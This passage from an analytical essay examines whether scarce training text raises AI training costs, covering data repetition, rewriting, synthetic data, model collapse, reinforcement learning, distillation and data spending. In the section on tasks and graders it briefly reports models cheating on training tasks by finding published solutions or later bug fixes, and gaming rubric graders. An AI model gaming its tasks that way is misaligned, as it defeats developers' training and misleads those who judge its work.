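Much of this advantage disappeared in later work. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and found the same gap at the usual weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. Strong weight decay lowered the losses to 3.48 and 3.42. The reported loss of a diffusion model is an upper limit on its true value, so the two are roughly equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly attributes the benefit mainly to randomly dropping tokens, and finds that ordinary models can match it with comparable measures against overfitting.

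Diffusion also looks unsuited to the largest datasets. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the compute at which it overtakes ordinary training grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. Their formula gives about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million unique tokens and 5 × 10^32 for 100 trillion, which is a million times the compute of Grok 4. The second figure is only a rough indication, because it applies the formula to a dataset a million times larger than those it was based on.

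| Method | Reported saving in text | Largest model | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.1 times (2.3 extrapolated) | 1.4 billion | 200 million |
| Weight decay and an ensemble | 3.75 times (5.2 extrapolated) | Five of 1.4 billion | 200 million |
| Hidden tokens, added to strong weight decay | 1.3 times | 1.4 billion | 200 to 400 million |
| Combined copies from repeated training | 12.9 times, against a simple reference | 1.8 billion | 100 million |
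| Diffusion | About 100 useful passes instead of 4 | 2.5 billion | 25 to 100 million |

### What five passes would cost

With m passes over U unique tokens, the earlier formula for the run that a stock of text can support becomes

C = 6(mU)²/r

where r is again the number of training tokens per parameter. A developer with 100 trillion unique tokens who reads them five times trains on 500 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 25 trillion parameters and the run takes 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. At $160 million for 10^26 FLOP, that costs about $120 billion, 25 times as much as the single-pass run, because both the model and the amount of reading are five times larger. The same factor applies at every ratio:

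| Training tokens per parameter used | One pass over 100 trillion tokens | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4.8 billion | $120 billion |
| 100 | $1.0 billion | $24 billion |
| 170 | $560 million | $14 billion |
| 700 | $140 million | $3.4 billion |

Repeating data therefore affects whether text will limit training before money does. With one pass through the data, text becomes scarce at a training cost of $10 billion or less, at or below the bottom of the forecast range of $10 billion to $100 billion. With five passes, there would be enough text to train a compute-optimal dense model at any cost in that range. Mixture-of-experts models, at perhaps 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, would reach five passes at $12 billion to $24 billion. They could probably make more than five, since repeated text keeps its value for longer at those ratios.

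Applying the same factor to the $43 billion run would be a mistake, because its 300 trillion tokens already include an allowance for repetition.

Scarcity still raises the cost of training. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, the 500 trillion tokens in the $120 billion run are worth 300 trillion fresh ones. Training the same model once on 300 trillion fresh tokens would cost $72 billion, so the shortage of text accounts for the other $48 billion.

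Finding the chips might be harder than finding the text. At the rate used earlier, the run would need about 25 million H100s for 100 days. That is more computing power than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have combined.

The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments. None of the repetition studies described here trained a model with more than about 9 billion parameters, and the minimum at five or six passes comes from models with at most 361 million. The model in the example is about 70,000 times larger than the largest of those. It also has about 70,000 times as much text as the largest case in that experiment, so z is nearly the same. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes hardly depends on size when text and model grow together, but they checked this only up to 1.2 billion parameters. A trend too small to see in their data could move the limit a good deal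 in either direction over a further 20,000-fold increase.

The five-pass figure is also an average across very different kinds of text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeated computer code lost its value much faster than repeated books. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated mathematics can largely replace new mathematics, while heavy repetition of Wikipedia articles clearly raises the loss. It concludes that no single threshold fits every subject. The order of the repeats also matters. Training on each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of returning to it after finishing the rest, raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

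Developers usually repeat only part of their text, which does less harm than repeating all of it. Chai and Xiong found that the harm was about a quarter of what their formula for whole datasets implies. This leaves some room for more repetition in the subjects where good text is rarest, but perhaps not much. Microsoft AI already trained on its mathematics text more than five times over, in a pretraining run that would cost only about $10 million at the prices used here.

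## Whether models can make the data they need

A developer that has trained on its mathematics text five times could have a model rewrite that text instead of training on it a sixth time. It could also have a model write new textbooks, or give the model problems to solve and train it on its own scored attempts. All of these methods use compute to produce training data. If they work well enough, a developer that runs short of text can make up for the shortage with more chips.

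### Rewriting existing text

To make data by rewriting, a developer gives a language model a human-written document and an instruction, such as to turn the document into questions and answers. The developer does this for millions of documents, mixes the rewrites with ordinary text, and pretrains a model on the mixture as usual. Most of the facts come from the original documents, while the rewriting model changes their presentation.

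For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. With larger amounts of data, training on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Training on only rewritten text was no faster than on web text. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may have come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter can do more cheaply.

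Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a harder baseline, a well-filtered web dataset called DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on DCLM alone gave an average of 13.8.

| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web text |
|---|---|---|
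| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Most of the improvement was in factual knowledge and reading comprehension. On two tests of common sense, the models did worse than those trained on DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from rewrites that look like test questions.

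Rewriting can also rescue pages that a filter would discard. Niklaus and colleagues took pages with the lowest scores for educational value, rewrote them as tutorials and mixed them with an equal amount of the best pages. A model trained on this mix scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for the best pages alone and 8.8 for the worst pages in their original form. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use only 10% to 40% of web text, so rewriting low-quality pages could enlarge the usable stock considerably.

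The rewriting model does not need to be large. A model with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion from the same family. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriting model with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. Variety seems to matter more than polish. SmolLM2's mathematics rewrites were better training data than Qwen3's, even though SmolLM2 finished only 68% of its solutions and Qwen3 finished all of its own. This is probably because Qwen3 began 7,619 of 10,000 rewrites with the same word.

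Small rewriting models can generate training data cheaply. Niklaus and colleagues generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $29,000, or six cents per million tokens, compared with about $9 to train on a million tokens in the 10^26 FLOP run.

Commercial developers already rewrite text on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for that model, made up of about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 0.8 trillion of code. The company built on its own method, *BeyondWeb* (2025), which beat another synthetic dataset by two to three percentage points in its tests of models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The gain did not shrink steadily as model size increased, but DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result.

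### What a rewritten token costs

Most studies of synthetic data treat the rewrites as free. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, instead charged them to the training budget. If N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model and R is the rewritten share of the D training tokens, the total is

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

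The 4 is 2 operations per parameter to read each token of the original plus 2 to write each token of the new version. When the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, producing a rewritten token and training on it takes 10N operations, compared with 6N to train on a human-written one.

Roberts and colleagues first studied the case where human text is plentiful and SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, does the rewriting. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to a predicted 32% at 10^22. They tested this prediction on a model with 22 billion parameters, and 32% worked better than the other shares they tried (0%, 50% and 100%). With 32% rewrites, the loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte over 16 collections of text, compared with 1.061 for human text alone.

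A third of that improvement came from the collection of computer code, while the loss on ordinary web pages hardly changed. SmolLM2's developers had trained it on large collections of code and mathematics, which the human text in this experiment lacked. Its rewrites therefore passed on knowledge from other human-written text, which would not help a developer that had already used all the available text.

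### Rewriting when human text runs out

Roberts and colleagues tested whether rewriting helps without that outside knowledge by limiting themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text. They trained a rewriter on one pass through this text, then on 4,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model so that it could follow instructions. The rewriter produced new versions of the same 5 billion tokens, and the researchers trained a new model, the same size as the rewriter, on a mixture of originals and rewrites.

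Mixing rewrites with human text beat repeating the human text alone at every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size and compute budget, the model trained only on human text overfitted and finished at 1.512 bits per byte, though its best saved version reached 1.241. The model trained on a mixture with 71% rewrites finished at about 1.165. The best share of rewrites rose with the budget, from 13% when there was enough compute for three passes to 71% when there was enough for 24.

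This is good evidence that rewriting gets more out of a fixed text, because the rewriter had learned almost nothing from elsewhere. But the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting, because Roberts and colleagues carried over their training settings from a small reference model and did not tune them against overfitting. Stronger weight decay can make repeated text much more useful.

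In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of human text. After they tuned the number of passes and the weight decay, the model reached a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of every document lowered the loss to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much human text. More rewrites seemed unlikely to lower it much further.

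Making the documents longer increased the gain from the same source text. Joining all the rewrites of a document and putting the original at the end made the data worth 1.64 times as much human text. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted a model-written explanation of how each piece follows from the text before it. This made the data worth 1.80 times as much human text, and the gain showed less sign of levelling off.

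Kim and colleagues used a separate model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite the text, so some of the gain may again come from that model's earlier training rather than from the original text. Producing the 32 rewrites took roughly 450 times as much computation as training the small model once on the original text.

If a 1.48- to 1.80-fold gain held for the whole web, the largest training run the text could support would cost 2.2 to 3.2 times as much, because that cost grows with the square of the amount of text. The baseline already included the gain from repetition, so this gain would be additional. It would extend the supply usefully, though far from indefinitely, and the estimate rests on an experiment that used 1/500,000 as much text as the web holds.

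### Writing new text

A model can also write entirely new documents. Kang and colleagues took random keywords from web pages and asked a model to write textbook chapters about them. Models trained only on these chapters did clearly worse than models trained on web pages. Models trained on a mixture with one third textbook chapters overtook the web-only models after about 20 billion tokens, but models trained on a mixture with two thirds never did.

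*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes a more controlled method. The developers took passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens. For each passage, one model wrote about 100 questions, with the difficulty, language and kind of person asking chosen at random. Another model received each question with its passage and a related one, then wrote out its reasoning and an answer. In a fifth of the cases, the right response was to refuse, correct the question or express doubt, so that a model trained on the data would not learn to answer everything confidently. Together with other exercises, these questions and answers make up SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens.

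A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents, by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests. But it scored well below other small models on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. A model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on SYNTH scored 10.0 on their tests, well below the 13.8 for one trained on DCLM. Training on SYNTH may be better for teaching a small model to answer questions in a particular format and recall a chosen set of facts than for teaching it general language.

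All of these methods start from something people wrote. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* tested training data with almost no connection to human writing, such as nested brackets produced by simple rules. With 100 million tokens of human text, using any of the compute on such data led to a higher loss than using all of it on more passes over the text. Compute can rearrange the information in a text and draw conclusions from it, but these patterns contain no facts about the world.

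### Model collapse

For a time, many people expected that training models on model-written text would make them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took a small, 125-million-parameter language model and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write another 64 tokens after each one. They then trained each new generation of the model on the previous generation's output. When they gave the fifth generation a passage about medieval church towers, it wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

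They called this model collapse. It begins with rare material. If a fraction q of all sentences mention some obscure fact, the chance that a sample of M sentences misses it completely is

(1 − q)^M

When a model is trained on a sample of an earlier model's text, a fact expected to appear once on average has about a 37% chance of being missing from the sample. The new model then never learns the fact and cannot pass it on. Over many generations, these losses add up and the text becomes less varied. Each model's errors also enter the next model's training data.

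The result depends on discarding the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that adding each generation's output to the existing data, instead of replacing it, avoids collapse. *Position* (2025) points out that the human share of this growing collection still falls towards zero, but the error does not grow without limit. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of repeated training, that the process stays stable when the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold.

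*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that mixing in human data does not generally remove the harm from synthetic data, and that the harm can be greater in larger models. But the study holds the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a human one. It therefore shows that human data is better than synthetic data, which few people doubt. A developer that has run out of human text has no more to use, so its alternative to synthetic data is to repeat the text it has. In the experiments of Roberts, Kim and their colleagues, adding rewrites was better than repetition alone.

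Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten text, but their textbook mixtures showed some of the damage the theory predicts. They tested only one generation, so models could still degrade slowly over several generations, especially if developers cannot tell which web pages people wrote.

### How scored attempts become training data

In reinforcement learning, people supply the tasks and a way to score them, and the model produces the rest. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical arrangement. At each step, the model gets 48 mathematics problems and attempts each one 16 times. A program checks the final answers, and the training procedure works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the others:

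advantage = score of the attempt − average score on that problem

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The procedure raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in failed attempts, in proportion to these advantages. Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to use ways of reasoning that lead to correct answers, even if no human has written them down.

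If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they left these problems out of the calculation and stopped using any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time.

This method uses a lot of compute for each piece of information. An attempt in the experiments could run to about 14,000 tokens, and each token takes about 8N operations to write and then train on. The whole attempt is then marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. A developer can also save the successful attempts and use them as ordinary training text.

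### How far more reinforcement learning helps

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how a model's success rate on new problems changes with the compute used for reinforcement learning. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is, and was about 2 for the paper's best method. At that value, the model makes 90% of its possible gain with three times C_mid and 99% with ten times, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

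The team fitted the formula to results from the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The ceiling for their best method was a success rate of about 61%.

Longer attempts, larger batches and a more precise calculation in the model's last layer all raised the performance ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model also outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. However, each curve describes one model and one set of tasks. The main experiments reused the same 53,000 or so problems, so they cannot show how much a larger set would have raised the ceiling.

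Reinforcement learning used to take a small part of the training budget. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, built by applying it directly to the pretrained V3 model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from its reasoning model o1 to the later o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In Olmo 3, an openly documented model, all the later training, including reinforcement learning, took about nine of 56 days, which gives a rough idea of the share.

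If a developer increased the compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning tenfold and left pretraining unchanged, reinforcement learning would make up 27% of total training compute. Another tenfold increase would bring it to nearly four times the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow this fast for only a few years, after which it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

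### Why tasks and graders can run short

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published an account for Epoch AI based on interviews with 18 people who build or use training tasks. A task has an instruction and a grader that scores the result. The model works in an environment, such as a folder of computer code or a copy of a shopping website, where it can act and see the results. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, developers combine several simulated programs to make tasks more realistic. For example, a model might be writing code when a simulated colleague sends a message asking for a new feature.

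A large supply of tasks is little use if models can cheat. Models have searched for published solutions, or looked through a project's later history to find how its programmers fixed a bug. The people interviewed called resistance to such cheating the most important sign of quality, and one said it takes "many many iterations". A flawed grader does more harm than no grader, because training then rewards the cheating.

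Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. Several people wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, there is a 72% chance that 16 attempts will all fail and the model will learn nothing. Making 64 attempts lowers that chance to 27% but takes four times as much compute. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Web pages remain somewhat useful for several passes, but a task stops being useful once the model has learned it, so a better model needs new, harder tasks.

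The builders said they could find experts but had trouble supervising them. They have to check that tasks are solvable and that contractors have not asked a language model to write them. One laboratory researcher complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy copies of websites. One founder said his company could earn more if it could produce more tasks of the required quality.

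Models might eventually build the tasks themselves. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that models would struggle to make good environments mostly on their own and that this would not change very soon. The post predates the strongest models of late 2026, so it is weak evidence about what they can do. Even a capable model would have to check its own graders, and whatever led it to make a mistake in one would also make that mistake hard to notice.

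### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can avoid much of this work through distillation, which in its simplest form means training a new model, the student, on text answers collected from a stronger model, the teacher. With full access to the teacher, the developer can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities show which other tokens would have been reasonable, while ordinary text shows only the one that came next.

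In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple tested this with teacher and student models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation needed less compute than ordinary training to reach a given loss, but only up to a threshold of compute that rose with the size of the student. With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well. A better teacher did not always help, because a student can fail to imitate a teacher that is far more capable.

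Whether using a teacher model saves money depends on who pays to train it. If a developer has to train a teacher and will use it for only one student, Busbridge and colleagues recommend ordinary training instead. But a company behind the leaders can use a teacher that somebody else has already paid for. In the first experiment by Roberts and colleagues, the 22-billion-parameter model came within 0.012 bits per byte of SmolLM2 using about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute. SmolLM2 was not a frontier model, but a company copying a frontier model would save money in the same way.

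Distillation relieves a shortage of data mainly for companies behind the leader. The leader has no stronger model whose outputs it can train on, so each advance it makes still needs fresh data or its own reinforcement learning. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies further behind prefer to train on good examples, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

A student model can outperform its teacher. In Roberts and colleagues' experiment, the student beat its teacher, SmolLM2, on 10 of the 16 collections of text. It remained far behind on computer code, where it depended most on SmolLM2's knowledge.

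### What generated data adds to the bill

Rewriting existing text to make up for scarce data can be expensive or nearly free, depending on the size of the model that does the rewriting. The formula from Roberts and colleagues gives the extra cost of rewriting part of the text for the $160 million run of 10^26 FLOP. The last column uses the generation speed that Niklaus and colleagues achieved with SmolLM2.

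| Share of tokens rewritten | Extra cost, rewriter as large as the model | Extra cost, rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | $34 million | $0.4 million |
| 71% | $76 million | $0.8 million |
| 100% | $107 million | $1.1 million |

By the same calculation, replacing the four repeats in the $120 billion run, which goes through 100 trillion tokens five times, with rewrites would add $64 billion if the rewriter were as large as the model being trained, and about $24 million if it were as small as SmolLM2. The estimates for large rewriters assume that rewriting uses chips as efficiently as training does. It probably doesn't, so those estimates may be too low.

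The evidence so far favours using small models to rewrite text, at least for changing its format. Nobody has shown that small models would do this well enough for training a frontier model. The most effective method in Kim and colleagues' study, inserting explanations into a document, presumably needs a model that understands the document well. If frontier developers need their best models for this work, scarce text could raise the cost of a training run by half or more, and developers would record the entire increase as spending on compute.

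In reinforcement learning, the model generates nearly all the text it trains on, so most of the cost of producing that text is compute. People still have to supply the tasks, which typically cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

### Where answers can be checked, and where they cannot

Generated data works best in mathematics and programming. SYNTH's developers took about 3,000 mathematics problems, changed the numbers at random and had a program recalculate the solutions. This method can produce an almost unlimited number of correct exercises. However, one environment builder told Barber and Denain that skill at mathematics transfers less well to other work. Programming tasks are nearly as convenient because a computer can test the code.

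Rewriting also helped most in mathematics and code. When Roberts and colleagues had only 5 billion human tokens, rewrites lowered their 3-billion-parameter model's loss on these subjects at every compute budget. For general question answering, human text alone was better until there was enough compute for more than six passes, and for the smallest model it was better at all but one budget. Nobody checked the rewrites for correctness, so checking cannot explain the difference. Rewriting a web page as a worked solution may help more when the page covers mathematics than when it covers general facts.

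Office work is in between. A grader can compare a finished spreadsheet with a reference copy, or confirm that the model found the cheapest flat on a copy of a rental website. Barber and Denain found that demand for such tasks was growing quickly, partly because companies consider the results valuable and measurable. If that continues, compute will be able to replace human examples for much more than mathematics and code.

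Even programming has parts that are hard to check. Solutions that pass the same tests may differ greatly in how easy they are to maintain. For legal opinions and medical advice, another language model usually grades the answers against a list of criteria. The model in training can then learn to satisfy the list without giving better advice, and more compute gives it more opportunities to do so.

When a grader is unreliable, developers can instead train directly on good examples, according to Barber and Denain. Someone has to produce or at least recognise those examples, so human expertise is again the scarce input.

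DePue's objection about unrecorded knowledge also holds, because a model cannot rewrite a document that does not exist or learn a hospital's scheduling rules from a simulation that lacks them. Once someone describes the rules, though, a developer can use compute to generate as many practice schedules as it wants.

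## What developers pay for data compared with computing

Developers have to pay people to produce data, for example by writing down a hospital's scheduling rules, turning them into exercises and checking a model's answers. Most available figures show that these payments are small compared with spending on chips and are not catching up with it, which suggests that they don't explain the rising cost of AI. But the figures for data are poor, and one well-known estimate puts the cost of human data above the cost of computing.

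### What developers buy

Most of the recorded spending on data goes to companies that recruit people to write good answers, grade models' answers and write marking criteria. Pay depends heavily on expertise. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, most data-labelling companies use workers in poorer countries who earn about $5 an hour. In August 2026, the recruiting arm of Surge AI, an American data company, was advertising $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. By October, recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

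The best available sales figures are for Mercor, a three-year-old company that supplies such experts to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That implies about $360 million for 2025. Gross revenue includes the money Mercor goes on to pay its experts, so it is the right measure of what developers pay for the work. About 91% of the revenue in the first half of 2026, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, which are large general-purpose models.

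About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents. At an assumed average of $100 an hour, their share would pay for about four million hours of work in six months. If the experts had spent every hour typing at 40 words a minute, they would have produced about 14 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion in the 10^26 FLOP run. Developers are therefore buying small amounts of material that the web lacks, rather than a replacement for web text.

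Training environments vary more in price. SemiAnalysis reports that a working copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Even 500 would cost only $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. But Contrary Research reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year. SemiAnalysis also believes that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which they can turn into programming tasks.

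Chinese developers also buy records of people using software. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives asking prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of office work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. Buyers have become more careful, and some now train models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

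Prices for existing text are harder to find. Developers license private archives, and DePue mentions that Anthropic has scanned books, but he gives no price for either. As a rough guide, an internal OpenAI forecast put the cost of acquiring training data at $500 million in the year of the forecast, falling to $200 million a year by the end of the decade, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Growing sales at Mercor and its competitors suggest that spending on data has not begun to fall, at least across the industry as a whole.

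The largest known bill for text is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case over its use of pirated books. BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* describes it as the largest copyright settlement in American history, and as still pending in June 2026. The sum is more than a third of Anthropic's estimated spending on research compute in 2025. But it is a one-off payment for books that Anthropic already had, so it does not show what a developer must pay each year for new text.

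### How much the industry spends

In December 2025, The Verge's *Feeding the machine* put developers' spending on data at over $10 billion that year, most of it from about five companies. The figure comes from rough estimates by investors and industry insiders, and the article warns that there are "no good statistics". DePue's figure for 2026 is lower, roughly $7 billion a year. He counts only sales by outside suppliers, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI is building its own team of experts, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" since it started, so some spending on data is recorded as salaries.

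The sales of the known suppliers add up to a total similar to DePue's. Mercor's sales had reached a rate of $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that sales at Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion. SemiAnalysis puts Surge at close to $1 billion, and Contrary Research gives $500 million for micro1, about $300 million for Turing and over $100 million for Prime Intellect. These figures total about $4.9 billion. Scale AI, dozens of small environment builders and the owners of licensed archives could supply much of the rest.

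Most of these figures are annualised from a recent month or quarter, so they overstate what a fast-growing company has actually sold. Market research firms, by contrast, underestimate sales. One puts the whole data-labelling market at $2.6 billion in 2026, which Mercor and Handshake alone appear to exceed.

Turing's chief executive has estimated that AI companies spend 10% to 20% as much on data as on compute. He sells data and would benefit if customers thought a large data budget was normal, so he has little reason to understate the figure.

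### The estimate that people cost more than chips

Zhu and Kang reach the opposite conclusion in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported compute cost of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The revenue was about 3.1 times the compute cost.

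Zhu and Kang also estimate that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew only 1.3-fold. They acknowledge that the 88-fold figure is largely due to Mercor, which grew from almost nothing, and they do not expect such growth to continue. The market as a whole cannot have grown that fast. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and Scale $870 million, according to Contrary Research. If total sales had grown 88-fold, they would have been only about $24 million in 2023. Surge was already working for OpenAI and Anthropic by then, and investors valued Scale at $13.8 billion in May 2024.

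Zhu and Kang support their argument with two case studies. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of compute. Zhu and Kang assume that each example cost $100, which would bring the data to $14 million, or 28 times the cost of compute. In the smaller SkyRL-SQL project, researchers used $360 of compute to train a model to write database queries, and Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 examples cost about $60,000. The MiniMax comparison is weak because they do not know what the company paid for the examples or whether people wrote them. They respond that data would still cost more than compute even if their assumed prices were ten times too high.

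When a developer uses an expensive task only once, the task can cost far more than the computing. If a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token makes 16 attempts of 14,000 tokens each, writing the attempts and training on them costs about 50 cents, assuming 8 operations per parameter for each token, 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. A task written by an expert can cost $1,000. Developers spread that cost by using the task in many experiments and for several generations of models. Attempts at complicated office or programming work can also be far longer, which raises the cost of computing.

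### Counting all the research compute

The main objection to Zhu and Kang's ratio is that its two sides cover different things. The data side includes everything the labelling companies sold in a year, whether customers used it for a released model, an abandoned one or an experiment. Scale's customers also included General Motors. The compute side includes only the final training runs of selected models, as Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes. At OpenAI, those runs took about a tenth of research compute in 2024.

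A fairer comparison is between a year of data purchases and a year of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. It based the estimate on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Surge and Scale together sold about $2.1 billion of services to all their customers, or $2.6 billion if SemiAnalysis is right that Scale's revenue exceeded $1.4 billion. Their total sales were therefore about half of OpenAI's spending on research compute, or less. Including the compute of Google, Meta and Anthropic, which also bought from them, would reduce the share further.

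Whether Meta spent more on data or computing depends on which computing costs are counted. It paid Surge $150 million in 2024, three times the amortised cost of the final training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost exactly Zhu and Kang's ratio. But if final runs took the same share of research compute at Meta as at OpenAI, the research compute behind that one model would have cost about $500 million, more than three times the payment to Surge.

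The narrower ratio still helps estimate what another company would pay to repeat a known training run. It does not explain why the leading companies' bills are rising, because they also pay for the experiments.

MiniMax and Z.ai allow a better test because their published accounts cover spending on both data and computing. Epoch AI's breakdown of those accounts doesn't list purchased data separately, so it presumably falls in the remainder after compute and staff, with other expenses such as marketing and rent. MiniMax's remainder was $86 million in the first nine months of 2025, compared with $142 million for research compute. Z.ai's was $48 million in the first half of the year, compared with $183 million for research compute. Unless they recorded data purchases elsewhere, neither company can have spent more on outside data than on research compute. Even the $14 million that Zhu and Kang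 assume for M1's data is only about a tenth of MiniMax's spending on research compute.

The accounts of the leading American companies allow for higher spending on data. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Almazora, and revenue of $4.6 billion, according to company filings cited in Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its expenses were therefore at least $12.6 billion, of which at least $5.3 billion went on costs other than compute, such as salaries, data and legal costs. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, The Energy Mag reported. It had expected to spend over $9 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, so up to $10 billion may have gone on researchers' pay, data and other costs. Neither company's accounts show how much of the remainder was spent on data.

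### What the text would have cost if anyone had paid for it

Most training text does not appear in these accounts, because developers collected it from the web for almost nothing. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate that paying the people who wrote it would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024.

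A simple calculation shows why the figure is so high:

cost of writing = tokens ÷ tokens written per hour × hourly wage

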